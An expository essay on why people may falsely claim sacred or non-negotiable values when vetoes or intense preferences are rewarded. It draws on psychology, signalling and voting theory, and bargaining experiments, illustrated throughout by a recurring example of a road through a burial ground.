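# False claims of sacred values when vetoes or strong feelings are rewarded

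## Sacred values and why people might overclaim them

A sacred value is a value its holder says must not be traded for money or other ordinary goods. People speak this way about human life, holy places, the graves of ancestors, old forests, and loyalty to a country or a faith. Psychologists also use the term "protected value" for much the same thing. When someone says a value is not negotiable, a group settling a dispute or making a collective decision will often give way, or at least give that person's view extra weight. Someone who merely dislikes a proposal can therefore receive the same deference by presenting the dislike as a matter of sacred principle.

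An absolute claim is a statement, true or false, that no benefit could justify giving way on some matter. Sincere absolutism means making such a claim and believing it. Tactical absolutism means making one without believing it, to give one's position more weight or to win concessions.

### What makes a value sacred

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance that precludes comparisons, trade-offs" and any other mixing with everyday values. Such values often come from religion, but their examples also include racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy. They explain that even a question about price can offend, because a person who works out what a friendship or a child is worth in money has already failed as a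 friend or a parent. In a footnote, they caution that a community's declarations about its sacred values are expressed preferences, which its members' actual choices may contradict.

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, start from the individual. In their account protected values come from rules about which acts are permissible, and people hold to these rules with little regard to results. This accounts for some otherwise odd answers. Someone with a protected value for forests tends to say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one. The same person may refuse to buy shares in a company that fells forests even if the purchase would change nothing for the trees, an example that comes from Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*

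Holding a sacred value does not commit anyone to an absolute claim. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, describe a study in which people read about a hospital administrator who had to weigh a boy's life against a million dollars for the hospital. Readers disliked an administrator who chose the money, but they judged the administrator more favourably when the choice was between two boys' lives. So a person may refuse all money for a burial ground and still give it up to save lives. "I will not take money for this" is a narrower claim than "nothing could justify this", and some people may overclaim by moving from the first to the second without lying about the value itself.

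### What an infinite value does to a sum

Suppose a public body adds up what a project is worth to each person, counting losses as negative, and goes ahead if the total is above zero. If one person's loss is infinite, the total is minus infinity, however many others gain. Baron and Leshner make the point with taxes. If you ask people how much extra tax they would pay to save a forest, a single infinite answer makes the average infinite.

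If a second person claims infinite value for something on the other side, such as the lives that a hospital on the same land would save, the total becomes infinity minus infinity. That has no defined value, so the method cannot rank the two options, even as a tie. Iliev and colleagues compare the decision maker to Buridan's donkey, which starves in a philosophical puzzle because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay. Probabilities do not help either, because an infinite loss multiplied by a one-in-a-million chance is still infinite. A remote risk to the forest would therefore count the same as its certain destruction.

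Probably nobody lives by infinite values. A parent may say that a child is worth everything, but Iliev and colleagues point out that this parent presumably would not risk jail by breaking into a closed drugstore to get a thermometer and check for a fever. We can avoid infinity by treating the sacred value as a constraint, which means ruling out every option that violates it and comparing the rest in the ordinary way. This is closer to the philosophical objection to cost-benefit analysis that Baron and Leshner quote from Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that some goods are of a higher kind and that norms forbid certain trades between higher and lower goods. Constraints work tolerably well with one claimant, but with two opposed claimants they can rule out every option, including doing nothing.

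In either form, one sentence from one participant can decide the outcome, and that is what makes a false claim worth making.

### Three readings of "this is not negotiable"

Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, offer three interpretations of a claim that an issue is sacred. The claim may be true, so the holder will not trade the issue. It may be a tactic for getting more. Or the issue may be pseudo-sacred, which means it is tied to a real sacred value that the holder will still trade if the consequences of standing firm are bad enough. In their experiment with business students, a focus on sacred issues produced more deadlock only when both sides believed they had a strong outside option, meaning what a party gets without an agreement.

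*Is the Issue Really Sacred?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes two land disputes that show how hard it is to tell whether a value is truly sacred. In the first, the ancestral land of the Yavapai, a Native American people, lay in the way of a proposed dam. A Yavapai teenager explained, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." In the second, the Lacandon Maya of Mexico, who believe that felling a tree removes a star from the sky, agreed to let the government harvest part of their forest. The article classes the Yavapai belief as truly sacred and the Lacandon belief as only apparently so. The second judgment seems too quick. By the tribe's own account, the deal kept as many stars in the sky as possible, and people who held the stars sacred would make the same deal if they expected to lose more of them by refusing. The article advises negotiators to back off if the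 claim is real and look for trades if it is not, which is sound enough but assumes that they can tell the difference.

Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, report that many policy makers consider all sacred values pseudo-sacred, since resources are scarce and nobody can devote everything to one cause. On this view, the Lakota Sioux, who have resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, are holding out for some greater material or psychological benefit. Atran and Axelrod reply that one can explain any refusal this way after the event, so the explanation predicts nothing. They accept that politicians exploit sacred values for votes and prestige. But in their surveys of Palestinians and Israeli settlers, adding a material incentive to a proposed compromise increased violent opposition among those who held the issue sacred, and it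 is hard to see why people who only wanted a better offer would respond like that.

Baron and Spranca found that the traits that go with protected values, such as anger at the thought of a trade, appeared even when the experimenters had no way of knowing which value a subject had in mind. A wish to display commitment therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. These findings establish that some people sincerely hold absolute values. They are much weaker evidence of how common such sincerity is among people who stand to gain from an absolute claim, since the respondents had no decision to sway. Baron and Leshner doubt that survey answers are mere posturing, but they also say that negotiators often use false claims of this kind as ploys.

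An outsider cannot easily tell the three cases apart, because people in all three say the same words and, for a long time, act the same way. Someone who turns down a good offer may be acting from conviction or waiting for a better one. Even an eventual surrender is weaker evidence of bluffing than it appears. A bluffer gives way when the bluff stops working, but a sincere person may also give way under pressure, regret it afterwards and go on holding the value. Speakers do not always know which case they are in, either. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may endorse "no benefit is worth the sacrifice of a pristine rainforest" without having thought of a cure for malaria, and their experiments show that some claims soften when an interviewer asks for such counterexamples. Someone who had never considered the counterexample was not bluffing. Iliev and colleagues rightly warn against inferring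 from this flexibility that the values do not exist.

### Why groups give such claims extra weight

Most groups are reluctant to ignore absolute claims, even though doing so would avoid the difficulty, and their reasons are mainly moral and political. If a group simply adds up gains and losses, many small gains can outweigh the ruin of one person, and people assert rights largely to prevent that. Under majority voting, a small community can lose every vote on matters that are central to its own life and marginal to everyone else's. Giving extra weight to its gravest objections protects it without letting it control everything. Forcing people to take part in what they believe is a serious wrong also injures them in a different way from denying them something they wanted, which is why many countries have excused conscientious objectors from military service even when they needed soldiers.

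Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, raise the possibility that the attraction to moral absolutes is also essential for social cohesion. They add that researchers have documented public deference to sacred values mostly where little was at stake, and that this deference must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

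These reasons to defer apply only to people who mean what they say, but the group has nothing beyond the claim itself to tell them from bluffers.

### Talk, signals and screening

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it is free to make, can't be checked and binds nobody (Farrell 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who thinks the two equally likely. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If high-ability Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her and believe the answer.

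Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, the demanding job is worth 2 to her in either case, while the undemanding job is worth 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. Applicants of high and low ability now all say "my ability is high", which is called pooling, so the statement carries no information. Given the employer's own payoffs, its best response is to ignore the statement and give everyone the undemanding job, which hurts the applicants who were telling the truth.

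A costly signal, an act that conveys information because it is worth its cost only to people of a certain kind, can restore the difference. Suppose the employer reserves the demanding job for applicants who complete a hard course, and the time and effort it takes subtract 1.5 from Sally's payoff. If she has high ability, taking the course leaves her with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is better than 0, so she takes it. If she has low ability, it would also leave her with 0.5, but the undemanding job gives her 1 without the course, so she doesn't take it. This is called separation, where people of different kinds act differently and the employer can learn from what they do. The course would fail to separate them if it subtracted only 0.5, because both kinds would take it, or if it subtracted 3, because neither would. In this example, the course is equally hard for both kinds of applicant, and it works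 because they have different amounts to gain. The textbook chapter *Signalling* instead models a case where education is harder for the less able.

In screening, the uninformed side moves first by offering terms that lead different people to choose differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), announcing that year's economics prize, gave the example of insurance companies that offer lower premiums in exchange for higher deductibles, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves. Customers who expect few accidents find this exchange attractive and others do not, so the insurer can infer a customer's risk from the contract they choose. A group that faces absolute claims could similarly attach terms to them that a sincere holder would accept and a bluffer would refuse.

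When a rule defers to absolute claims and people give up nothing by making them, every opponent of a proposal wants the group to think their objection is sacred, whether it is or not. They are like Sally in Farrell and Rabin's example, who wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. Opponents whose objections are not sacred may not all claim that they are, since, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge, people in reality lie less than game theory suggests they should.

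### The road through the burial ground

In a simple example, five representatives must decide whether to build a road through a burial ground. Four would gain 2, 2, 2 and 1 in some common unit, for a total of 7. The fifth objects. If the objection is ordinary, the fifth loses 4, and the group's net gain is 7 − 4 = 3. The four could pay the fifth 5, and everyone could come out ahead. If the burial ground is sacred to the fifth, no payment can compensate for the loss. Only the fifth knows whether the objection is ordinary or sacred.

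A majority vote approves the road by four to one in both cases. The vote doesn't measure intensity, meaning how much each person gains or loses. Suppose the group adopts a more considerate rule and drops the road whenever someone makes an absolute claim. A sincere fifth representative makes the claim and keeps the burial ground. An ordinary objector who speaks honestly loses 4, but can avoid that loss by falsely making the same claim.

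| | The group builds the road | The group drops the road |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is ordinary | The five gain 3 in total | **Believing a bluff:** the five forgo 3 |
| The objection is sacred | **Overriding a conviction:** the fifth suffers a loss that no payment can make good | The four forgo 7 out of respect for the fifth |

A group that never accepts an absolute claim will never fall for a bluff, but it will override every real conviction that stands in its way. If it accepts all such claims, it will override no real convictions but fall for every bluff. Which error to risk depends on how likely and how bad each one is. Let *p* be the probability that the objection is sacred, given that the fifth has made an absolute claim, and let *L* be the net harm of overriding a conviction, after subtracting the 7 that the others gain. On average, building the road does better than dropping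 it when 3 × (1 − *p*) is greater than *p* × *L*. If the group sets *L* at 27, the two sides are equal at *p* = 0.1, so it should build only if it puts the chance of a real conviction below one in ten. If it sets *L* at infinity, any chance above zero is enough to stop the road, and evidence about sincerity makes no difference unless it rules out a real conviction with certainty. For weaker evidence to count, the group has to treat overriding a conviction as very bad but not infinitely bad.

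The rule also affects *p*. If people gain more by making an absolute claim, more ordinary objectors will make one, and the group will have less reason to believe any claimant, including one whose relatives lie in the burial ground.

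## Checking whether a scoring rule rewards exaggeration

Before anyone makes a false claim, a group can check on paper whether its decision rule encourages them. The group picks one person and writes down what that person really wants. It then lists every report the rule allows that person to make and works out the result of each, holding everyone else's reports fixed. If a false report gets the person a better result than an honest one and carries no penalty, the rule rewards exaggeration in that case. The group then repeats the check with different reports from the other people, because a lie may help only in some situations. A rule that passes in every situation is incentive-compatible, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

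The cost in "costs nothing" can be a fee, a loss of influence over some later decision, or a penalty if the lie is discovered.

### The road on a scale from −10 to +10

Suppose the five representatives from the burial-ground example score the road instead of voting on it. Each reports a whole number from −10 to +10, and they build the road if the total is above zero. If the fifth representative's objection is ordinary and everyone is honest, the scores are +2, +2, +2, +1 and −4. The total is +3, so they build the road.

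The check shows that the fifth representative can gain by exaggerating. The other four scores sum to +7, so any report of −7 or lower stops the road. Reporting −10 makes the total −3 and saves the fifth a loss of 4, without any penalty. The fifth doesn't need to know what the others will report. If their scores sum to *S*, an honest −4 stops the road when *S* is 4 or less, while −10 stops it when *S* is 10 or less. The exaggerated report therefore never does worse than the honest one, and does better whenever *S* is between 5 and 10.

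The supporters can make the same calculation. Once the fifth has reported −10, the supporter who honestly reported +1 can switch to +10 and raise the total to +6. If all four supporters report +10, the total is +30. When everyone reports an extreme, the total is ten times the difference between the number of supporters and the number of opponents, so the rule becomes a simple majority vote. The scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels, and a fifth representative with a sincere and overwhelming objection would also report −10 and lose.

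Changing the scale cannot fix this. A mild objector and a desperate one both want the road stopped. If a stronger report ever stops a road that a weaker report would not, the mild objector has a reason to make the stronger report. Removing that reason requires treating the two reports alike, so that intensity has no effect. In a yes-or-no decision, therefore, no rule can be incentive-compatible if it uses reports of intensity that people can make without giving anything up. The same argument applies to absolute claims, including those that work as a veto. A rule meant to respond to intensity has to make people give something up, such as money, when they make strong reports.

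### Averages and medians

Averaging the scores makes no difference, since the average is above zero exactly when the total is. Using the median, the middle score when all five are in order, does make a difference.

| Reports | Total | Decision by total | Median | Decision by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, +1, −4 | +3 | Build | +2 | Build |
| +2, +2, +2, +1, −10 | −3 | Drop | +2 | Build |
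| +10, +10, +10, +10, −10 | +30 | Build | +10 | Build |

The fifth representative's score is already below the median, so lowering it further doesn't change the median. But the middle row also describes a fifth representative who reports −10 sincerely, and the median is still +2. The median resists exaggeration here because it amounts to a majority vote. With an odd number of people and no scores of zero, it is positive exactly when a majority of scores are positive.

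The two rules also differ when a group has to choose an amount. Suppose five representatives must decide what share of the burial ground to leave untouched, and their ideal shares are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 percent. If they all answer honestly, the average is 38 percent. The fifth can raise it to 40 by asking for 100. The three who want least respond by asking for 0, which pulls the average below 40, so the representative who wants 40 asks for 100 as well. With three requests for 0 and two for 100, the average is 40, and nobody can bring it closer to their ideal by changing their request.

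Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, analyse this kind of rule in general. Each person compares their ideal with the result the others would produce. If a moderate request would close the gap, they make it, but otherwise they request one end of the scale. In a large population, almost everyone requests 0 or 1, the ends of the model's scale.

The result can still stay fairly close to the honest average, because exaggerations in opposite directions partly cancel. In the example it moved only from 38 to 40. Renault and Trannoy calculate that if the average ideal in a large population is 0.5, strategic requests shift the result by at most about 0.2, while the median ideal could be anywhere from 0 to 1. But when the average ideal is below 0.25 or above 0.75, the strategic shift can be larger than the gap between the average and the median.

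So averaging can settle an amount tolerably well even when people exaggerate, but it is a poor way to find out who cares most. The representatives who wanted 40 and 90 percent made the same request.

The median share in the example is 30 percent, and those who want more cannot raise it by asking for 100. They could move it only by asking for less than 30, which would take it further from what they want. Answering honestly is therefore the best strategy for anyone who likes a result less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. But the median also stays at 30 if the fifth comes to regard any digging as desecration and sincerely asks for 100.

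### How much an official can believe

A group might replace the formula with an official who listens to the objector and uses judgment. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. An informed sender sends a cheap-talk message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Economists call the simplest version the uniform-quadratic case. Suppose the harm that the road would do to the burial ground is a number from 0 to 100. Only the objector knows the number, and the official thinks all values are equally likely. The official wants to set a level of protection equal to the harm, but the objector always wants a level 10 points higher than the harm. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual level and the one they want.

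Exactly honest reporting cannot last, because if the official believed every number, an objector who knew the harm was 40 would report 50. The official would learn to subtract 10, the objector would add another 10, and so on.

A vaguer message can still be truthful. Suppose the objector can only say "minor", which the official takes to mean a harm below 30, or "serious", which the official takes to mean 30 or above. The official's best response is the middle of the range, which is 15 for "minor" and 65 for "serious". An objector who knows the harm is exactly 30 wants a level of 40, which is 25 points from either response, and so is indifferent between the two words. If the harm is 20, the objector wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and so would gain nothing by exaggerating and says "minor". If the harm is 50, the objector wants 60, which is closer to 65, and truthfully says "serious".

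With a different gap between the two sides' wishes, the messages can be finer or coarser. An objector exactly on a boundary must still be indifferent between the messages on either side of it, so each range is wider than the one below it by four times the gap.

| Extra protection the objector wants | Largest number of believable messages | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 4, 16, 36 and 64 |
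| 5 points | 3 | about 13 and 47 |
| 10 points | 2 | 30 |
| 25 points or more | 1, which conveys nothing | None |

The more the objector's interests differ from the official's, the less precise the messages the official can believe. Messages are least precise at the top of the scale. Even when the objector wants only 2 points more than the official, every harm from 64 to 100 gets the same message. Someone facing a catastrophe therefore has no believable way to distinguish it from a fairly serious loss, and an absolute claim is an attempt to do so.

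These are the most informative outcomes possible in the model. There is always another in which the official expects to learn nothing and ignores whatever the objector says. Sobel and Crawford also assume that the two sides at least partly agree, since both want more protection when the harm is greater. In the original yes-or-no decision about the road, even an ordinary objector wants the road stopped, so the official learns nothing from what the objector says, as in the example of Sally and the better-paid job.

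### Large elections and small committees

In evaluative voting, people grade each option on a scale, and the option with the highest total wins. Approval voting is the same rule with only two grades, 1 for approving an option and 0 for not approving it.

Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, ask whether finer grades help if people vote strategically. They call a ballot extremal if it distinguishes between the candidates and is not a mixture of other available ballots. On a scale from 0 to 20, the extremal ballots give every candidate either 0 or 20, but not all the same grade. They prove that two rules that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. Grading from 0 to 20 is therefore strategically equivalent to approval voting, and the nineteen grades in between make no difference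 to who can win.

In a large election, a ballot matters only if it breaks or creates a tie for first place, and a single ballot barely changes how likely each tie is. Each point given to a candidate is therefore worth as much as the point before it. Suppose a voter grades candidates from 0 to 20 and values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0. The voter gives A the top grade and C the bottom one. A point for B gains the voter 6 if it makes B beat C, but loses the voter 4 if it makes B beat A. If those two close contests are equally likely, each point for B helps the voter on average, so B should get 20. If a close contest between A and B is twice as likely as one between B and C, each point hurts on average, so B should get 0. The honest grade of 12 is as good as the better extreme only if the two effects exactly balance, in which case every grade for B is equally good.

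The result fails for small electorates, where one ballot can have a large effect and the exact totals matter. Imagine that the five representatives are choosing between a northern route, a river route and the burial ground, with grades of 0, 1 or 2. The fifth likes the northern route best, can accept the river route, and gives them 2 and something still to be decided. The burial ground gets 0. The fifth knows that the other four have produced one of two sets of totals:

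| Others' totals: north, river, burial ground | Fifth gives river 0 | Fifth gives river 1 | Fifth gives river 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 1 | North wins | North wins | North and river tie |
| 0, 3, 3 | River and burial ground tie | River wins | River wins |

Only the middle grade both makes the northern route win where it can and keeps the road off the burial ground where that route can't win. Exaggerating in either direction risks a worse result. An earlier working paper, *Overstating*, reports that extra grades do not significantly change which candidates can win, even in small electorates.

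This offers little reassurance to a small committee making a yes-or-no decision. With only two options, there is no middle option to grade, and an objector never does worse by reporting −10, however few people take part.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that this problem is very general. Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, at least three options can win, and people may hold any ranking. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide the result. Using scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem, because under any such rule that isn't a dictatorship, someone's best report sometimes depends on what other people do.

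The theorem does not cover a choice between two options, where a majority vote is incentive-compatible. It also does not cover choosing the median share of the burial ground. The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but the median is incentive-compatible only if each person has an ideal share and likes shares less the further they are from it on either side. The theorem also does not cover rules that use payments.

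The theorem also doesn't show how much manipulation there will be. A rule fails its test if one person can gain by manipulating it in one possible situation, even if that situation almost never occurs and nobody would recognise it. The simpler argument about mild and desperate objectors is more relevant to the road, because it applies to a choice between two options.

### Do people exaggerate as much as theory predicts?

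The best field evidence comes from France, where researchers asked people who had just voted in presidential elections to vote again under experimental rules. These second votes did not count. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports on the 2017 trial. In theory, strategic voters give every candidate either the top or the bottom grade. In the town of Hérouville, only 11.7 percent of ballots used just those two grades on a scale from 0 to 3, and 4.5 percent on a scale from 0 to 5. Strategy matters most for candidates who might win, but even among the grades given to the five major candidates, the figures were only 18 and 8.7 percent.

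About 35 percent of voters did not use the full range of the 0 to 5 scale, usually because they thought no candidate deserved the top grade. This reduces their influence. A voter who gives a favourite 3 and a rival 0 moves the gap between them by 3 points, while someone with the same preference who gives 5 and 0 moves it by 5. Baujard and colleagues conclude that longer scales give otherwise equal voters unequal weight, depending on how strategically they vote.

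*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar reluctance to use the top of the scale. In 2012, voters in Strasbourg graded ten candidates from 0 to 20, the scale that French schools use. About 42 percent of the grades were 0, counting candidates whom voters left blank. Only 3 percent were 20, while 10 percent were 10, the usual pass mark, which strategic voters would have had no reason to give.

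Extreme grades are not proof of exaggeration, either. In 2017, among voters who did not approve of Marine Le Pen, 93 percent gave her the lowest grade on both scales, and many of them may have meant it. Some people also assume that the scale runs from their worst option to their best, so they give those two options the lowest and highest grades. A −10 for the road could mean "the worst thing you could do to me" or only "the worse of these two options", so a group that wants comparable scores has to say what the ends of its scale mean.

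The numbers on the scale also affect how people grade. In the 2017 trial, voters were less willing to give −1 on a scale from −1 to 1 than to give 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though each was the lowest of three grades. They were especially reluctant to give −1 to little-known candidates, but Le Pen's score hardly changed. According to *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, people in a laboratory with money at stake used different scales in similar ways, so the reluctance may come from what a negative grade seems to imply about a real candidate. On a scale from −10 to +10, mild objectors may therefore understate their objections while determined ones do not.

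There is less evidence from decisions with real consequences. Renault and Trannoy describe a French training tax that firms must pay but can divide among schools and colleges as they like. This works like a weighted average vote. Firms typically gave everything to one institution, as the theory predicts, though small firms may have done so partly to avoid paperwork. Renault and Trannoy also mention an experiment on the average rule by Marchese and Montefiori, who found little misreporting and a result between what honest and strategic reporting would produce.

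People sometimes choose the ends of a scale even when they have nothing to gain from the result. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, surveyed 3,551 Americans about ten policies. One group said how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy, and another also rated its personal importance. A third group had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies. The credits needed rose as the square of the number of votes on a policy, so one vote took 1 credit, two took 4, and ten took all 100. In the first group, answers on gun control bunched at strong support. Answers in the third group were more spread out, because casting many votes on one policy left fewer credits for the others.

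To see which answers reflected real concern, the researchers told respondents they were in a lottery for $100 and asked how much of any prize they would give to campaign groups. The credit votes predicted these donations better than simple ratings of strength did. Adding the question about importance helped less consistently. But the credits had drawbacks, including a dropout rate of 6 percent against 1 percent. The answers didn't decide any policy, so the experiment shows that a budget helps measure intensity when people have little reason to manipulate the result. If the votes counted, people could save their credits for issues where the outcome was close.

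On this evidence, people exaggerate much less than a purely strategic voter would, at least when the rule is new and their votes don't count. Baujard and colleagues expect people to vote more strategically if such a rule were adopted, because parties and the media would explain how to use it. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in expressing themselves. A representative who wants to stop a road has a clearer opportunity to exaggerate than they did, because in a group of five he can easily see that one lower number would change the result.

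Widespread honesty also doesn't protect a group from the few who exaggerate. If all five representatives go to the ends of the scale, the result is at least a majority vote, but if only one exaggerates and the other four are honest, that one stops a road that would have left the group better off.

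## What a veto does to bargaining

When an exaggerated objection stops the road, the four supporters can offer the objector something in return for consent. An objector with a veto can therefore use a false claim either to stop the road or to get more in return for letting it go ahead.

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gave the classic account of why vetoes encourage false claims. An agreement that would benefit everyone usually has a range of terms that everyone could accept. Each person wants the terms that favor them most, so each hides how much the agreement is worth to them. This effort is wasted for the group, because whatever one person gains by it comes out of someone else's share. When everyone must agree, each person's consent is worth as much to the group as the whole gain from agreeing.

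Buchanan and Tullock expect holding out to become a bigger problem as more people must consent. If one of two people refuses to settle, that person is plainly responsible for losing the gains. In a group of three, the deal also depends on two other people, so each person feels less responsible and is slower to concede. Majority rule weakens the incentive to hold out, because the others can replace a stubborn member of the majority with someone from the minority. They give the example of towns where a property owner can get an exception to the zoning rules unless 20 percent of nearby owners protest. Winning over 80 percent of the neighbours is much easier than winning over all of them.

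### The price of consent to the road

Since the supporters gain 7 and an ordinary objector loses 4, any payment from 4 to 7 would leave nobody worse off than having no road. If the supporters pay 5, the objector ends up 1 better off and they keep 2. But if the objector convinces them that the loss is close to 7, they may pay nearly 7, leaving the objector almost 3 better off.

Claiming that the burial ground is sacred is a risky way to get that payment. If the supporters fully believe the claim, they drop the road and the objector gets nothing, instead of the 1 that an honest deal would have brought. If the objector makes the claim and then accepts 7 in cash, the claim looks false, or at least exaggerated. A bluffer who wants money therefore needs the others to think that consent is very expensive but not impossible. The bluffer might hint that the ancestors could tolerate a road if the community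 received a new cemetery and a generous fund for its upkeep. A sincere objector might propose the same thing, because moving the graves with proper rites may really satisfy the duty owed to the ancestors, so the group can't treat the proposal as proof of a bluff.

The supporters can hold out too. The one who gains only 1 can claim to gain nothing and refuse to contribute. If each of the five insists on a net gain of 1, they demand 5 in total when there is only 3 to share, and they lose a road that could have benefited them all.

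### Refusing in order to look expensive

Piazolo and Vanberg turned this informal argument into a model in *Legislative bargaining with private information* (2024; journal version 2025). A proposer has one unit of money to win the votes of two responders. Each responder has a breakdown value, which is what they get if the talks collapse, and only that responder knows it. If the first proposal fails, the talks may end or the proposer may get one more try. If the second proposal also fails, the talks end and the proposer gets nothing.

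Suppose each responder's breakdown value is independently 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability, and a failed first vote leads to a second round with probability 0.8. Even if both values are 0.4, the proposer can satisfy the responders by giving them 0.4 each and keep 0.2, so there is always a deal that benefits all three.

Suppose the responders are Ruth and Tom, and Ruth's breakdown value is 0.1. Under unanimity, the proposer offers Tom 0.4, which he is sure to accept, and Ruth 0.2. Her 0.2 is twice what she would get if the talks collapsed, but she may still do better by refusing.

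If the proposer expects anyone with a value of 0.1 to accept, he or she will infer from a refusal that Ruth's value is 0.4, and must offer her 0.4 in the second round. Offering Tom 0.4 as well would leave the proposer a certain 0.2. Offering Tom 0.1 leaves 0.5 if he accepts, which he does half the time, so the proposer prefers this gamble, which is worth 0.25 on average. Ruth therefore gets 0.4 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, an average of 0.25. Allowing for the chance that there is no second round, refusing is worth 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 to her, so she turns down 0.2 in order to look hard to satisfy.

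Ruth demands even more if Tom might vote no. If she votes yes and he votes no, the deal fails and she has revealed that she is easy to satisfy, so the proposer will offer her only 0.1 in the second round. To avoid this, she holds out for 0.4, just as she would if her breakdown value really were 0.4. A chair who takes a trial vote before the terms are settled can put honest supporters in the same position.

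Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one of the two responders. If Ruth refuses, the proposer can get Tom's vote in the second round and offer her nothing, and she loses even her breakdown value when the deal passes. Refusing is now worth only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to her, from the chance that the talks end before the proposer can exclude her, so she accepts 0.2.

| Smallest first offer a responder accepts | Breakdown value 0.1 | Breakdown value 0.4 |
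|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, when the other is sure to vote yes | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Unanimity, when the other votes yes only if their value is 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Majority rule | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With these numbers, the proposer's best plan under unanimity is to offer one responder 0.4 and the other 0.22. The talks then collapse 30 percent of the time, even though a deal that benefits everyone always exists. Under majority rule, the proposer offers one responder 0.08 and the other nothing, and the proposal passes at once.

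Majority rule achieves this by overriding real opposition as well as false. If both responders have a breakdown value of 0.4, one gives it up for 0.08 and the other for nothing. Piazolo and Vanberg find that responders with the high value always prefer unanimity.

Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) tested the model in a laboratory experiment. Under unanimity, responders behaved as though a "no" vote had value as a signal, and groups agreed less often than under majority rule. The results under majority rule only partly matched the theory, which predicts that responders will accept low offers for fear of being excluded.

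Earlier experiments on unanimity had similar results. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg found that individuals rejected offers more often under unanimity than under majority rule, so the extra delay came partly from people's behaviour and not only from the need for more votes. Their follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule whatever the group size, but contrary to their expectations, the difference was no greater in larger groups.

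### Why a few obstinate people attract imitators

Ruth pretends that her price is higher than it is. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) modelled a more extreme pretence, in which bargainers imitate people who will never compromise. In their model, two people divide a sum that shrinks while they argue. Each has some chance of being obstinate, which means demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. A bargainer who isn't obstinate cares only about how much they end up with.

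If only obstinate people demand 70 percent at first, anyone who hears that demand knows that waiting is useless and accepts 30 percent. But then ordinary bargainers can get 70 percent by making the same demand, so some of them will imitate the obstinate ones.

Imitation makes the demand less believable, which causes delay. Suppose both sides have demanded 70 percent of 100, and the sum shrinks by a tenth each round. A side that gives in now gets 30. If it waits one round, it gets 63 if the other side is a bluffer who then gives in, and 27 if the other side is obstinate and it has to give in itself. If bluffers give in after one round, waiting is better unless the chance that the other side is truly obstinate is above eleven in twelve. But bluffers know that the other side may be bluffing too, so they also wait, and the sum keeps shrinking.

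People who sincerely refuse to compromise can make bluffers more believable in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the obstinate people in the model want a particular share, while someone with a sacred value may refuse every payment. Imitating such a person perfectly would earn a bluffer no money, but it would still work for one who only wants to stop the road. A bluffer who wants money can instead imitate people who demand a particular concession, such as a different route and a large memorial.

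Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Each pair began by stating the shares they wanted. If the claims were incompatible, each person repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. When the researchers added computer players with fixed demands, the human players imitated them, as the theory predicts. Some people instead opened with a modest claim compatible with the fixed demand. Overall, aggressive demands were more common and conflicts lasted longer than the model predicts.

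In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) tested whether the chance to walk away would discourage people from pretending to be stubborn. In Oslo and Copenhagen, 392 people took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10 percent each round. In some sessions, everyone knew that a quarter of their opponents would be computers that demanded 70 percent and never accepted less. In some sessions, either person could also end the talks, which gave each of them a third of the sum. This was slightly more than the 30 percent that the computers left them, so people had no reason to give in to a computer or to anyone imitating one.

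| | Nobody can walk away | Either side can walk away with a third |
|---|---|---|
| Computers present: people who first demanded 70 percent | 45% | 13% |
| Computers present: average delay between two people | 1.6 rounds | 0.3 rounds |
| No computers: people who first demanded more than two-thirds | 11% | 10% |

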